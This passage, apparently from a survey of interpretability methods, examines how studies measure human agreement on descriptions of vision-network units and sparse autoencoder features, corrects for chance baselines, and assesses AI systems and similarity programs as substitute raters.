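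In the residual replacement project, raters judged whether features were interpretable. They saw a blind mixture of sparse autoencoder features and ordinary neurons, 640 per layer, and scored each as "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). The researchers worried that their own familiarity with the field might bias them, so they also recruited 16 people from outside it. Both groups gave the features higher average scores than the neurons in every layer. This supports the use of sparse autoencoders, but two people who both answer "yes" may interpret the same feature differently.

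### Deciding when two readings are the same

Agreement on free-text answers depends on which answers count as matching. Suppose five people read one panel and write "dog noses", "snouts", "puppies", "fur" and "no common theme", which makes ten pairs of answers. If only answers naming the same body part match, one pair agrees (10 per cent). If any reference to dogs counts, the first three answers match one another and three pairs agree (30 per cent). If the coder also assumes that "fur" means dog fur, six pairs agree (60 per cent). Researchers therefore have to fix the matching rule before the coder sees the answers, and the coder shouldn't know which result they hope for.

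A generous rule also increases chance agreement. If 30 per cent of all the answers in a study mention dogs, two people who looked at different panels will both mention dogs 9 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure chance agreement by shuffling the answers between panels and applying the same rule again. They can then use the resulting agreement rate as pₑ in the formula for kappa.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used hand matching for what they describe as the first quantitative assessment of images made by activation maximisation. They studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They generated 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 channels of the last convolutional layer, half of the 4,096 units in the fully connected layer that follows, and 995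 of the 1,000 output units. Five or six people judged each panel.

Participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. If they answered "yes", they named it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". They learned from training examples to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. When at least 80 per cent of the participants who saw a panel of images answered "yes", the researchers judged whether the names belonged to the same rough class. They also compared the names with the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

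| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Readers' names agree | Names match the top photograph's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |

Agreement of 80 or 90 per cent in the hidden layers applies only to the few units that got past the first question. These were 11 of the 256 units (4.3 per cent) in the last convolutional layer and about 63 of the 2,048 in the fully connected layer. Quoting the 89.5 per cent agreement without the 4.3 per cent would wrongly suggest that the result covers the whole layer.

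Those 11 units are still more than chance would produce. If every participant had said "yes" to 21.7 per cent of panels at random, about 0.9 per cent of panels, or two units in the layer, would have received a "yes" from at least four of their five readers. (The paper's text gives the threshold as over 80 per cent, which would require all five readers to say "yes" and make chance an even less likely explanation.) The "yes" answers cluster on particular panels, so some panels do look more like objects than others.

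Gale and colleagues matched answers generously, counting "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer. They also counted it as agreement when some people wrote "green peppers" and others "apples" for one unit in the fully connected layer. A stricter coder would have treated those as different answers, since a unit for apples and a unit for anything green and rounded would respond to different photographs. Gale and colleagues say that most answers needed far less interpretation than the drink answers, but they don't report how often a second coder would have made the same decisions.

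The question was too narrow to distinguish five people who all saw stripes from five who saw nothing in common, because both groups would have answered "no". The experiment therefore shows that few hidden units in AlexNet produce pictures of recognisable objects, but not that people disagree about the rest or find them meaningless. The output units provide a check on the pictures. Every output unit has a class, yet for about 41 per cent of them, fewer than 80 per cent of the answers were "yes". Some of the failures in the hidden layers must also come from the pictures or the question, but these can hardly explain why the share of units reaching 80 per cent was more than ten times lower there.

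For the hidden units, the names that readers agreed on usually differed from the class of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly. The readers could still be right, because a single photograph doesn't define what a unit means and hidden units needn't correspond to classes at all. But they could also agree on a wrong name, especially since the images came from a generator network, which could add details that mislead every reader in the same way. Gale and colleagues then compared several numerical measures of selectivity and concluded that even the most selective hidden units were poor object detectors.

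### Descriptions of features in newer models

AlexNet is now a historical model, and interpretability researchers have largely turned from single units to sparse autoencoder features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared such features across six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

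Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the final representation of each model. These autoencoders keep only the 38 largest entries and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising large entries. They produced 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models, too many to show to people. To choose comparable sets, the researchers picked 559 photographs covering the broad categories in ImageNet. For each photograph, they took the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction, leaving out features active on more than a tenth of all image patches. Some features came up repeatedly, so this gave between 545 features, for CLIP, and 1,305, for ViT-B.

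Each feature came with a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and nine heatmaps. The study recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The analysis included the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, passed all four attention checks and took a normal amount of time. They gave about 13,400 responses in two tasks: pointing to where a feature would be active in a new photograph, and describing the feature in a sentence.

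For the description task, the researchers chose about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the easiest for people to point to through the hardest. Participants wrote descriptions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told participants that each trial concerned one "target visual element", so anyone who saw no common theme could only say so in the free text or report low confidence. The analysis included 4,470 descriptions, about 2.5 per feature.

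Colin and colleagues calculated two scores from the descriptions. *Agreement* is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. *Plausibility* is the average similarity between a description and nine small crops, each cut from one of the photographs around the point where the feature was most active. They used MPNet, a language encoder, to compare the descriptions with one another, and CLIP to compare them with the crops.

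| Model | Agreement (median) | Plausibility (median) | Confidence (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.493 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 0.519 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 0.440 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.443 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.433 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.458 | 0.260 | 3.41 |

People agreed most about the features of ViT-B, and the four foundation models all scored below both supervised ones. This counts against the expectation that more capable models are easier to understand. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between the agreement scores and the models' performance on classification or on dividing a scene into its parts, but with only six models, they could have missed a moderate one.

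DINOv2 drew the highest confidence and the lowest agreement. Its median agreement is only 0.007 below CLIP's, so its last place among the foundation models means little. The 0.086 gap from ViT-B matters more, because people were just as confident about DINOv2's features as about ViT-B's. Across the six models, the rank correlation between confidence and agreement is about −0.2. Colin and colleagues report a weak positive correlation of 0.30, presumably over individual features. Both correlations are too weak for one reader's confidence to replace asking a second reader.

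Confidence is still useful alongside the other scores. Low agreement with low confidence suggests that a panel is ambiguous and that people know it. High confidence in a description that doesn't fit the pictures suggests a mistake that the person interpreting them won't notice without help.

People may disagree partly because some features are active over large parts of an image. When a feature covers half a landscape rather than just an animal's ear, people have no single place to look and must guess what the bright regions share. Agreement was higher for models with more concentrated features, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Colin and colleagues tested many such relationships on the same six models, so this one needs to be confirmed on others.

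The features also depend on the training run. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 features had a close match in the new set, compared with 84 per cent of the DINOv2 features. Agreement about what a feature means therefore doesn't show whether another autoencoder would have found it.

### What a similarity score measures

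MPNet turns each description into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Software can use this measure to compare thousands of descriptions quickly and consistently, and can match related words such as "snout" and "muzzle" without a human coder.

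The score measures how similar people's descriptions are, so 0.433 doesn't mean that 43 per cent of readers gave the same answer. No set value separates "same reading" from "different reading". The same average can also reflect different patterns of agreement. If three people describe a feature and the similarities of the three pairs are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.46, all three descriptions are loosely related. If the similarities are 0.90, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is still 0.47, but two people gave nearly the same description and the third wrote something else. With only two or three descriptions per feature, the average for any one feature is also very uncertain, even if the median over 300 features is fairly stable.

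Two related interpretations can get a high agreement score even when the difference between them matters. "The ears of a dog" and "the nose of a dog" share most of their words and both describe a dog, but one of them must be wrong if the feature responds to a single body part. People also count as agreeing when they all make the same mistake, such as taking the background of an image for its subject.

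A more serious problem is that Colin and colleagues report no chance baseline for agreement. Descriptions of unrelated features still tend to be somewhat similar, since they are all short English sentences about things in photographs. Colin and colleagues argue that the description scores need no correction for chance because all the models share the same embedding space. For plausibility, they report a baseline of 0.19, the average similarity between descriptions and pictures of different features, so SigLIP's median of 0.253 is 0.063 above chance and ViT-B's is 0.083 above it.

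A shared space puts every model's score on the same scale, but it doesn't show how much agreement to expect by chance. As with kappa, the score can be rescaled to (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is the observed agreement and B is the average similarity between descriptions of different features. If B were 0.20, ViT-B's 0.519 would become 0.40 and DINOv2's 0.433 would become 0.29, so people would agree somewhat less about DINOv2's features than about ViT-B's. If B were 0.40, the scores would become 0.20 and 0.06, and people would barely agree about DINOv2's features beyond chance. B may also differ between models, because if most of a model's selected features concern animals, people will give similar descriptions even for different features. Researchers could calculate B from descriptions they already have by pairing each one with descriptions of other features from the same model.

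The plausibility score has a zero point but a narrow range. In an example from the study, extending the description "stingray" to "stingray's bulging eyes" raised its similarity to the pictures from 0.261 to 0.29. That gain of about 0.03 is larger than the 0.021 difference between the best and worst models. The difference between models could still be real, because it averages over many descriptions. When the researchers repeated the scoring with six other encoders, ViT-B scored above SigLIP every time. The score measures only how well a description fits the nine crops, so it can support a name for the feature but not a claim that the feature responds selectively to what is named. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct way to test a description against the feature.

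Two findings make it less likely that the agreement scores merely reflect habits of wording. Models with higher agreement tended to have features that people could point to in new photographs (correlation 0.82) and to have higher plausibility (correlation 0.80). Both correlations are calculated from only six data points, and the second falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

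Researchers can also judge descriptions without comparing them with one another. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language descriptions of deep visual features*, labelled neurons in ordinary language and, according to Colin and colleagues, measured the quality of the labels by retrieval accuracy. A researcher could test human descriptions in a similar way by giving one person's description to someone new and asking which of ten panels it describes. Someone guessing at random would be right 10 per cent of the time. "Snouts" and "dog noses" can both lead a person to the right panel, without anyone having to decide whether they mean the same thing. The difficulty depends on the other nine panels, so a fair test would include some that are easy to confuse with the right one.

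### Agreement on ratings

Some studies report agreement on a rating scale, but their figures are not evidence about what features mean. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores statistics about each component of a network in a structured record, which they call a Manifestation Unit. A language model uses these records to answer questions such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" Fifteen people rated the system's explanations, nine for a network that generates faces and nine for a small image classifier, so some rated both.

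The raters scored text written by a language model rather than interpreting features themselves. They rated it on seven qualities, including comprehensibility, correctness and usefulness, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Pairs of raters gave the same score 32.1 per cent of the time for both networks. Their scores were within one point 78.4 per cent of the time for the face network and 75.9 per cent for the classifier. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.021 and −0.009, both close to zero. Chouman and colleagues describe the figures for scores within one point as strong practical agreement.

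That description is wrong because random ratings over three adjacent points would produce the published agreement rates. Suppose two people ignore the explanations and each choose 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Of the nine equally likely pairs of scores, three are identical, so exact agreement is 33 per cent. Another four differ by one point, so 78 per cent are within one point. The average score would be 4.0, and the actual averages were 4.01 and 4.05. Random ratings would also be expected to give an alpha near zero.

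Experts scored more strictly than beginners, which Chouman and colleagues offer as another reason for the low alpha, but the difference is too small to account for it. Experts' scores were lower by 0.41 points for the face network and 0.65 for the classifier. A consistent difference like this lowers alpha even when people agree about which explanations are better. For the face network, 46.3 per cent of pairs were one point apart and 21.6 per cent at least two, so the average squared difference between two raters was at least 0.463 + 4 × 0.216, or 1.33. Even if every pair had combined a beginner with an expert, the gap of 0.41 would contribute only 0.41² = 0.17 to this average, or about 13 per cent. For the classifier, the same calculation gives about 30 per cent, and the true share must be lower because many pairs didn't combine a beginner with an expert.

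The researchers also cite Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares rankings, so it isn't affected by how strict each person is. They report 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier as a sign that people agreed about which qualities were stronger. Nine people who ranked the qualities at random would get 0.11 on average, so the face network's value suggests weak agreement and the classifier's suggests none. Calculating alpha among the experts alone, or after subtracting each person's own average, would test the explanation more directly.

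These results don't prove that the raters were careless. If all the explanations were about equally good, even careful raters would have had little to agree on, just as two raters have few chances to agree on a rejection when almost every feature is interpretable. But the ratings can't distinguish better explanations from worse ones. To measure agreement on such a scale, a study should include some explanations that are known to be bad.

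### AI systems as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to show the pictures to AI systems as well. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot study with four human raters and two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. The study compared MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS as ways of making synthetic images for 100 features of a DINOv3 model. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating pictures. EnergyDPS, which the paper introduces, steers an image generator towards pictures that activate the feature while keeping them as close as possible to natural photographs.

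Raters saw four images in a square, without the name of the method or the number of the feature. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and scored how clearly they could see it, from 1 for not at all to 4 for very clearly. The average scores were:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
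| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, which is good evidence that its images look clearer, but they agreed on little else. The third human rater found almost nothing in the MACO images, while the first found them nearly as clear as those from EnergyDPS. The paper's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but the plain averages of the four human scores are 2.02 and 1.79, which reverses their order. The raters may have judged different numbers of features, which could explain the mismatch. Either way, the order of those two methods is uncertain because there were only four human raters and they differed so much.

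Zhou and colleagues measured agreement by converting the descriptions to vectors with CLIP and calculating the variance around their average, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. The variance was 0.292 for MACO, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.251 for EnergyDPS, where lower values mean more similar descriptions. If all the vectors have length 1 and equal weight, the variance of six descriptions is 5/6 of (1 − c), where c is their average cosine similarity, so c is about 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. The differences are small, and the researchers give neither a chance baseline nor a margin of error. These values also can't be compared with the 0.43 to 0.52 in the study by Colin and colleagues, because the two studies used different encoders.

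The AI raters were instructed to identify the most salient shared concept and return a sentence, so they had to name one even when the images shared nothing. They could express doubt only by giving a low score. A description scored 1 still carries a quarter of the weight of one scored 4, so guesses about meaningless panels contribute to the variance.

GPT-5.4's average score for EnergyDPS is 2.90, almost the same as the published human average of 2.92, but this doesn't show that it can replace human raters. If one rater gives 4 to half of the features and 1 to the rest, and another does the opposite, both average 2.5 but disagree about every feature. Researchers need to compare the scores and descriptions feature by feature, and check whether an AI system agrees with people as closely as people agree with one another. Two AI systems trained on similar data may also share mistakes, so agreement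 between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

In a further test, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the only rater. It rated EnergyDPS images for 100 sparse autoencoder features and 100 ordinary neurons, and gave 74 per cent of the features a score of 3 or 4, compared with 28 per cent of the neurons. The direction of this result is credible because human ratings in the residual replacement project also favoured features over neurons, but the percentages come from one model's ratings of one kind of image.

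Chouman and colleagues compared human and AI ratings of their written explanations. For the face network, people gave an average of 4.01, GPT-5.1 gave 4.25 and Claude-Opus gave 4.60. The researchers attribute the higher AI scores to a known tendency of language models to favour fluent, well-organised text. People and the AI systems also ranked the seven qualities differently. Comprehensibility came fifth for people, second for GPT-5.1 and sixth for Claude-Opus, and GPT-5.1 scored correctness lowest, although people placed it third. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that the order was preserved, with comprehensibility and coherence at the top for people and AI systems alike.

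Given these results, AI raters have a useful but limited role. They can sort thousands of panels so that people spend their time on the ones that look promising or confusing. People should also read a sample of the panels the AI raters reject, since a feature an AI system can't describe may still be obvious to a person.

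## Testing whether a reader can predict a feature's response

Five people may all write "dog snouts" under a panel whose unit responds to fur, and comparing their answers would not expose the mistake. To find it, someone has to use the label to predict how the unit will respond to photographs outside the panel, then run those photographs through the network. If the unit responds to snouts, a photograph of a pig should activate it more than a photograph of a sheepskin rug. If the rug activates it more, the label is wrong.

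People also get some predictions right for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines an explanation's usefulness as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The second probability is the chance baseline. Researchers have usually assumed that it is 50 per cent when people choose between two images, but it can be higher, and how much higher varies between networks.

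### Nine networks compared

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the forced-choice task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) to test whether people understand the units of larger networks more easily. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units, so fewer of them should have to represent several features, and because networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans.

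The nine networks ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1, which the researchers call GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B). The researchers included two versions each of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B: an ordinary version trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and a CLIP version trained on 400 million images.

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. (Colin and colleagues report 80, but 63 people answered 40 questions each and every unit received 30 answers, which makes 84.) As in the original experiments, participants saw nine strong and nine weak references and chose between two extreme photographs. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

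With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored no higher on any other network than on InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. People also scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on all seven networks for which the researchers made both.

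The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from scale, but the study could have missed a benefit of two or three points. Units within the same network differed much more than networks did, so a network's average is a poor guide to whether a particular unit is readable.

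Borowski and colleagues tested people only on photographs that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations. Scores fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, where the strong query still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. With synthetic references, people did little better than chance on the harder questions. The units that were easiest with extreme queries were not reliably the easiest with less extreme ones.

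The test might be unfair to participants if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and another lower down, because the reference photographs came only from the top. The researchers found that the activations formed a single smooth peak, which they take as evidence that the test was fair. But a polysemantic unit can also produce a single peak if, for example, cats cause its highest activations and cars cause slightly lower ones that overlap with them. Whether or not the units were polysemantic, nine photographs from the top of the range didn't prepare people for photographs only a little further down.

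### Choosing by elimination

Participants can also use the weak references for the shortcut mentioned earlier, ruling out the query that resembles them. If the weak references all show corn and one of the queries does too, a participant can choose the other query. The shortcut works best when the weak references come from a few easily recognised classes.

Colin and colleagues measured its effect by replacing the strong references with photographs that show little or nothing about what the unit responds to. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how much each one activated the unit and took the replacements from around rank 25,000. They left the weak references in place. If people could answer only by understanding the unit, they should have scored 50 per cent.

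For ResNet-50, 62 people answered 2,480 questions and scored 60.0 per cent (95 per cent range 58.1 to 62.0). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, 46 people answered 1,840 questions and scored 53.6 per cent (51.3 to 55.9). Both scores are above 50 per cent, and the shortcut helps people more with ResNet-50. Easier elimination may therefore explain ResNet-50's lead in the 2023 study (83 per cent to 80).

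| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 now ahead. They give its advantage over the baseline as 27 points, although the published figures make it 26.4. The last row, which they don't calculate, rescales the scores in the same way as agreement scores, using (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is now the score and B the baseline. The result is 0.23 / 0.40 = 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 0.264 / 0.464 = 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, so the two networks are practically level.

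The two corrections differ because subtraction gives a lower result when the baseline is higher, even if people recognise the feature equally often. Suppose people recognise the feature in a fraction u of the questions and score B on the rest, as they would with uninformative references. Their overall score is then A = u + (1 − u)B, so u = (A − B) / (1 − B), which is the figure in the last row. Subtraction gives u(1 − B) instead. The last row assumes that elimination works as often on questions where people recognise the feature as on the others. If the feature is most obvious in the questions that people can solve by elimination, the formula gives the wrong value for u.

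Even the subtraction doesn't firmly establish a reversal. ViT-B/32's advantage is 26.4 − 23.0 = 3.4 points. The margins of error on the two baselines are about 2.0 and 2.3 points, and 2,520 answers per network would give margins of about 1.5 and 1.6 on the original scores. The combined margin is √(2.0² + 2.3² + 1.5² + 1.6²), or 3.8 points, so the advantage could be zero. This calculation leaves out the variation between units, which would widen the margin. The original scores and the baselines also come from separate groups of participants.

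The control experiment still matters because it shows that the correct baseline depends on the network and isn't 50 per cent. Studies that compare networks or kinds of features should measure a baseline for each and publish it with the raw score. Readers can then try either correction and see whether the ranking changes, in which case it isn't a finding about the networks.

The same problem arises in research on language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares two methods of translating directions inside a language model into lists of words, and scores how coherent each list is. The newer method scored higher, but it also did so on randomly generated matrices, and without that comparison the improvement would have looked far greater than it was.

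### Pointing to the feature

Colin and colleagues then designed a task with only one test image, so participants couldn't answer by eliminating the other. In their study of six vision transformers, participants saw a sparse autoencoder feature's pictures, then clicked where they thought the feature was active in a new photograph. The resulting score, called *localizability*, measures whether people can locate a feature, which they may be able to do even if they can't name it.

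To score a click, a program needs to know where the feature really is. Colin and colleagues estimated this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph many times over and builds a heatmap from the effect on the activation. Let p be the percentile of the clicked point among all the points of the heatmap, and let m be the percentile of the heatmap's mean value. The score s is

s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p) / m, if p is below m,

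s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

Suppose a few bright areas pull the mean up to the 70th percentile, so m = 0.70. A click at the 94th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.90. A click at the 35th scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25. The formula adjusts for how much of a photograph a feature covers, which can be half of it or only a spot.

A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level, but the expected score for random clicking can be lower. In the example, a random click has a 70 per cent chance of landing below the mean, where scores average 0.25, and a 30 per cent chance of landing above it, where they average 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. For a more concentrated feature, with m = 0.90, it is only 0.30, so the expected score for random clicking still varies between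 features.

People tend to look at the main object in a photograph, and the researchers chose features that mattered to the model's classification, which are often on that object. Someone who ignored the feature's pictures and clicked on the dog in every photograph of a dog might therefore score well. The study had no group that clicked without seeing the feature's pictures, so nobody knows how much of each score comes from clicking on the main object, or whether this helps some models more than others.

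The table gives the median scores with RISE and with HSIC, another heatmap method, which the researchers used to rescore the same clicks.

| Model | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |

ViT-B, which learned from labelled photographs, comes first with both methods. It leads the best of the four foundation models by 6.3 points with RISE but only 1.4 with HSIC. ViT-S drops from second with RISE to fourth with HSIC, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues describe the broad order as preserved. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, but with only six models that correlation isn't statistically significant.

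The HSIC heatmaps are estimates, just as the RISE heatmaps are. The two methods largely agree about where a feature is strongest. When the researchers scored the peaks of the HSIC maps as clicks on the RISE maps, the median scores were 0.89 to 0.95. But participants had also seen RISE heatmaps among the feature's pictures, so they may have learned where RISE tends to put bright spots. The HSIC scores help check for this. They support the claim that people can locate ViT-B's features at least as well as those of the newer models, but they don't establish how large the difference is.

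### Are concentrated features easier to read?

The strongest pattern in the pointing scores concerns how tightly a feature's activation clusters in a photograph. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index,

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x lists the values of the heatmap's n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is their sum, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels of equal brightness, the ratio is 4/2 = 2 and H is 0. With one bright pixel and three dark ones, the ratio is 1 and H is 1. Two equally bright pixels give (2 − 1.41) / 1, or 0.59.

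Models with a higher average H had higher pointing scores, with a correlation of 0.91. People's descriptions had also agreed more for these models. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 with RISE and 7.5 points higher with HSIC.

As with agreement, the correlation is based on only six models, and those with concentrated features may differ in other ways that also help people. For example, their broad grouping of objects may be closer to human judgements of similarity, and this closeness had a correlation of 0.84 with the pointing scores. The measure of concentration and the answers for scoring the clicks both came from RISE, so errors in its heatmaps could affect both. The scoring formula probably doesn't explain the correlation, since it gives random clicks lower scores on concentrated features.

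In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found none. In the seven networks they checked, the rank correlation between the contrast of a unit's activation map and people's forced-choice scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. The two results are compatible. People who have to click on a feature need to know which part of the scene matters, but forced-choice participants can recognise the right kind of scene without knowing this, so concentration may help them little. The 2023 study also compared neurons within a network, while the 2026 study compared averages across models. Concentration may therefore predict how well people can locate a feature but not how well they understand it.

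### Neurons against sparse features

Before the pointing study, several of the same researchers had used the forced-choice task to compare neurons with sparse features. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) started from 80 neurons of ResNet-50. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used a method called CRAFT to find the main directions in the layer's activations on those photographs. CRAFT has a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the activations as sums of a small set of directions, with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs and compared it with the original neuron.

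The analysis covered 15,720 answers from the 393 people who passed the checks, out of 560 recruited for three experiments. In every experiment, people chose the correct answer significantly more often for the sparse directions than for the neurons. The advantage grew with depth in the network. Removing a sparse direction also usually lowered the score of the predicted class more than removing the neuron did, so the network relied more on these directions.

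The second experiment tried to block the elimination shortcut. If the strong references showed certain breeds of dog, the researchers looked for weak references of the same breeds. When there weren't enough, they widened the search to broader categories. In the deepest layers, people's scores for neurons dropped sharply from the first experiment, as one would expect if they had been ruling out the wrong class. Across all layers, however, the change in the gap between neurons and directions was not statistically significant. The researchers consider the control only partly successful because many questions could be matched only by broad category.

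Sparse directions have a consistent advantage, but part of it may come from how the researchers chose them. They began with a mixed set of photographs for each neuron and kept the direction that dominated most of them, which favours a large, visually uniform group. A direction picked at random from the same set might have been harder to recognise. The experiments also had no baseline with uninformative references for each condition. In the later control experiment, baselines differed by more than 6 points between networks, and they could also differ between neurons and directions.

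The researchers say that the task measures the *visual coherence* of a set of pictures, which they call only a loose proxy for interpretability. People can group similar pictures without being able to explain why they belong together. A sparse feature with a high score has pictures that look alike, which should make it easier to interpret, but someone still has to write an interpretation and test it.

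### Replacing the human participants

The 2023 study cost about $12,000 for 767 units, so testing every unit of a network with people would be very expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and was tuned to match human judgements.

For each query q, their program calculates

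Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋),

where s is the average similarity to a set of references, E₊ is the strongly activating set and E₋ the weakly activating set. The probability of a correct choice is σ(k × [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]). Here q₊ and q₋ are the strong and weak queries, k is a constant fitted to human scores, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the strong query has similarities of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.30 for the strong query and −0.10 for the weak one. With k = 5, chosen for illustration, the probability is σ(2), or 88 per cent. The unit's *machine interpretability score* is the average over 20 such questions.

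The researchers fitted the constant on 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. Across all the judged units, the machine scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. The researchers put the maximum possible correlation at 0.82 because the human scores are imprecise. For example, if a unit's true score is 80 per cent, 30 answers give a margin of error of about 14 points.

For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98 across 14 experimental conditions, since two networks were tested in several settings. These settings were presumably the easier and harder versions of the task. They differ more from each other than the networks do, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the correlation for units is more informative.

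A further experiment tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. The researchers picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. The 236 participants did better on the units the program had rated easiest than on those it had rated hardest. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it. This is good evidence that the program can predict how people will do on the forced-choice task.

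It also reproduces the elimination shortcut that people use. If both queries in the example had a similarity of 0.40 to the strong references, those references would be uninformative, but Δ would still be 0.10 for the strong query and −0.05 for the weak one. The probability of a correct choice would be σ(0.75), or 68 per cent, entirely because the weak query looks more like the weak references than the strong query does.

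An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex features. If so, a network can score highly because its units respond to simple features, even if nobody can explain how it recognises objects.

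Researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units from 835 models. Average scores per model ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). The human study covered nine networks, far too few to settle whether accuracy and score are related. Most of the difference between models came from their least readable units, which a small random sample can easily miss.

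The score is less trustworthy for features whose photographs don't look alike. A feature for the space between two objects might respond to both a gap between cups and a gap between buildings. A person may notice the gap, while a program that compares whole images may rate the two scenes as dissimilar. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers found no systematic difference between the scores of ordinary units and sparse autoencoder features, although people did better with sparse directions in *Local vs distributed representations*. The two studies used different methods to find the sparse features, so both results could be right. Testing people on the same autoencoder features would show whether the program misses something that people see.

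### Predicting activations from a description

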